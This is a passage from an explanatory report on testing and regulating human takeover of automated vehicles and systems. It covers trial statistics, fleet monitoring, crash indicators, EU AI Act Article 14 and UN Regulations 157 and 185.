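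Testing the safeguards separately takes fewer trials. If 300 hand-overs and 3,000 automatic stops all succeed, the upper limits on the failure rates are 1 in 100 for the driver and 1 in 1,000 for the fallback. Multiplying them gives 1 in 100,000, which would take 300,000 hand-overs to show in a test of the whole system. The confidence that both limits hold is at least 90 per cent, somewhat lower than for each limit alone. Like layer-of-protection analysis, however, this calculation assumes that the safeguards fail independently. Rain can dazzle the driver and blind the cameras at once, so the designer also has to test some cases in which conditions are difficult for both the driver and the fallback.

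People who know they are in a test also behave differently. They expect something to happen, they have slept, and they have just heard the instructions, which is probably one reason why manufacturers' test drivers took over so quickly. Simulators can also bias the result in the other direction, because a crash there hurts nobody and some participants may take less care. More participants won't remove either bias. If ordinary users fail five times as often as participants, and a trial establishes a failure rate of at most 1 per cent, the rate on the road could still be as high as 5 per cent.

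Researchers can reduce the problem by giving each participant only one request, after a long and uneventful drive. This captures surprise and some boredom, but every observation requires a new person, so establishing a limit of 1 per cent takes 300 people. The trial still can't reproduce what happens after a year in which the car has hardly ever needed help.

### Monitoring in service

A fleet produces hand-overs much faster than a laboratory. If 10,000 cars each make one request a week, the fleet produces 30,000 hand-overs in three weeks, with ordinary drivers who are no longer thinking about the system. If one hand-over in 10,000 fails, there will be about 52 failures in the first year. Most of these should end in an unplanned stop if the car has a sound fallback, but without one, some would end in crashes. A road trial should therefore start with few cars and a fallback that has already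 been tested.

Monitoring also covers uses that the analysis could not classify as safe or unsafe. Ngabonziza and colleagues point out that verification tools usually compute only an approximation of the states a system can reach, so some uses may remain undecided. Designers can record those uses and watch for them in particular.

Since crashes are rare, companies also look for warning signs such as short gaps between cars. The European Commission tested such indicators on recorded drives that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that summarises UN documents on vehicle rules. Judged by distance to the vehicle ahead, a randomly chosen crash looked more dangerous than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving 88.3 per cent of the time. For time to collision, the figure was 83.2 per cent.

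A good crash indicator might flag 80 per cent of crashes and 20 per cent of normal driving. If one stretch of driving in 100,000 ends in a crash, the indicator raises about 25,000 false alarms for every crash it flags, which makes it useless for predicting a particular crash. It could still help a company notice that gaps between vehicles have become shorter across its fleet since the last software update, provided that the indicator measures what goes wrong in hand-overs. The gap between vehicles would not show that a driver was confused when taking over on an empty road.

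### What the law requires

Three sets of rules directly address how operators oversee machines or take over from them. Each sets out some points that an inspector can check and leaves others to judgement.

| Rule | What an inspector can measure | What it leaves vague |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | whether the operator can override the system, and whether stopping it leads to a safe state | how often and how quickly the operator must catch an error |
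| UN Regulation 157 | the timing of requests, warnings and automatic stops; signs that the driver is available | how much time is "sufficient", and whether the driver understands the situation |
| UN Regulation 185 | whether the car checks the user and reaches a fallback state; reports from service | when a user is "suitably engaged", and how many people a test needs |

#### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and halt the system with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The system must also help them stay aware that they may tend to rely on it too much.

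Nobody has to comply with Article 14 of the EU AI Act yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The earlier date applies to uses that the Act itself lists, such as AI safety components in electricity supply. The later one applies to AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as lifts. Cars have their own approval rules, so Article 14 matters more for control rooms than for Level 3 driving.

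The article concerns what the design makes possible, so a plant could provide an override button, a clear display and a training course and still have an operator who approves every wrong recommendation. An inspector could ask for the results of exercises with planted errors as evidence of effective oversight, but the article sets no pass mark. The stop button also requires a safe state to stop in, which an aircraft in flight and a running chemical reaction don't have.

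#### UN Regulation 157

This regulation on automated lane keeping has applied since 22 January 2021, and United Nations records list 57 parties to it. An amendment in force since January 2023 raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*.

When an automated car requests a takeover, it must strengthen the warning within 4 seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the car brings itself to a stop, but it must first keep driving for at least 10 seconds after the request, except in cases such as a severe failure. The car must also keep checking that the driver is available, based on at least two signs from the last 30 seconds, such as blinking or deliberate movement. Its own screens must stop showing films or other distractions as soon as the request appears.

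Ten seconds is generous compared with the times drivers needed in the takeover experiments. By the log-normal estimate, only about 1 per cent of older drivers who were reading would need longer to make their first input. But at 130 km/h the car covers 361 m in that time, so its sensors or map must identify well in advance where it will no longer be able to drive itself.

It is less clear what happens when a driver responds too soon. The regulation counts a driver as attentive based on their gaze or head movements. A driver who grabs the wheel after one second and looks ahead could pass the check while still working out why the car needs help.

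Governments are still amending the regulation. A British proposal from May 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), would require manufacturers to report critical incidents to the authority that approved the car.

For Level 2 cars, UN Regulation 171 keeps the driver responsible throughout. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, only an automated driving system may let the driver disengage from driving. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objects to newer rules that let drivers take their hands off the wheel. It argues in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* that people become less attentive as the car does more, which was also Bainbridge's point about monitoring automation.

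#### UN Regulation 185

In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules also cover systems that rely on a *fallback user*, the person who takes over on request. They have two versions, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26, for countries with different approval systems.

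Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent it to member countries on 30 July 2026, and it will take effect six months later unless more than a fifth of them object. The other version does not directly affect drivers either. In its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the US agency NHTSA explains that each country has to adopt it through its own procedures and may decline to do so.

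The central standard is that the system must drive at least as safely as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Manufacturers must support this with a safety management system, a safety case (a structured argument with its evidence) and monitoring in service. According to minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on these than on fixed tests with pass marks. This approach suits technology that changes quickly, and no fixed list of tests could cover every road, but it depends heavily on how well each authority can judge a manufacturer's argument.

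Hand-overs are one of the weaker parts. In September and October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC proposed changes, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. They want "suitably engaged" to mean that users can physically reach the controls, look at several relevant areas and have shown an appropriate response. The present text also doesn't clearly define when a car-initiated hand-over begins, so a manufacturer could time it from an early notification or from the final request. The proposals would rule out the early notification as a starting point, require stronger warnings for users who don't react, and require an automatic stop if too little time remains for a hand-over.

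One proposal matches the last row of the STPA table. The car would gradually reduce its control as the driver takes over, and could increase it again if the car became unstable. This would help a driver who misjudges a bend, but the car could also resist a deliberate swerve, so the proposal needs the same care as the case of the sleeping driver.

Even clear requirements need a matching test. The UK found that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no assessment and some assessments have no requirement. The guidance on trials is also inconsistent. A European Commission proposal of April 2026, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), explains what counts as "sufficient" testing of the fallback response, but drops earlier references to the number of users and to statistical methods. Another Commission proposal from the same day, also on GlobalAutoRegs, encourages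 manufacturers to justify their number of participants with calculations and not to test only on engineers. Under the first proposal, a manufacturer could present 30 successful hand-overs as sufficient, although that result is consistent with a failure rate of almost 10 per cent.

FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* argues on behalf of motoring clubs that a car's ability to drive doesn't show that an everyday driver can operate it safely. An assessor could therefore ask for the failure rate among first-time users, with its upper limit, and for the same figure from cars in service.

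The rules for remote assistance are also unfinished. A British paper from October 2026 suggests considering new requirements for how a car performs when expected remote support doesn't arrive, as happened when San Francisco's traffic signals went dark. The group responsible for amending the rules must deliver its drafts by January 2029.
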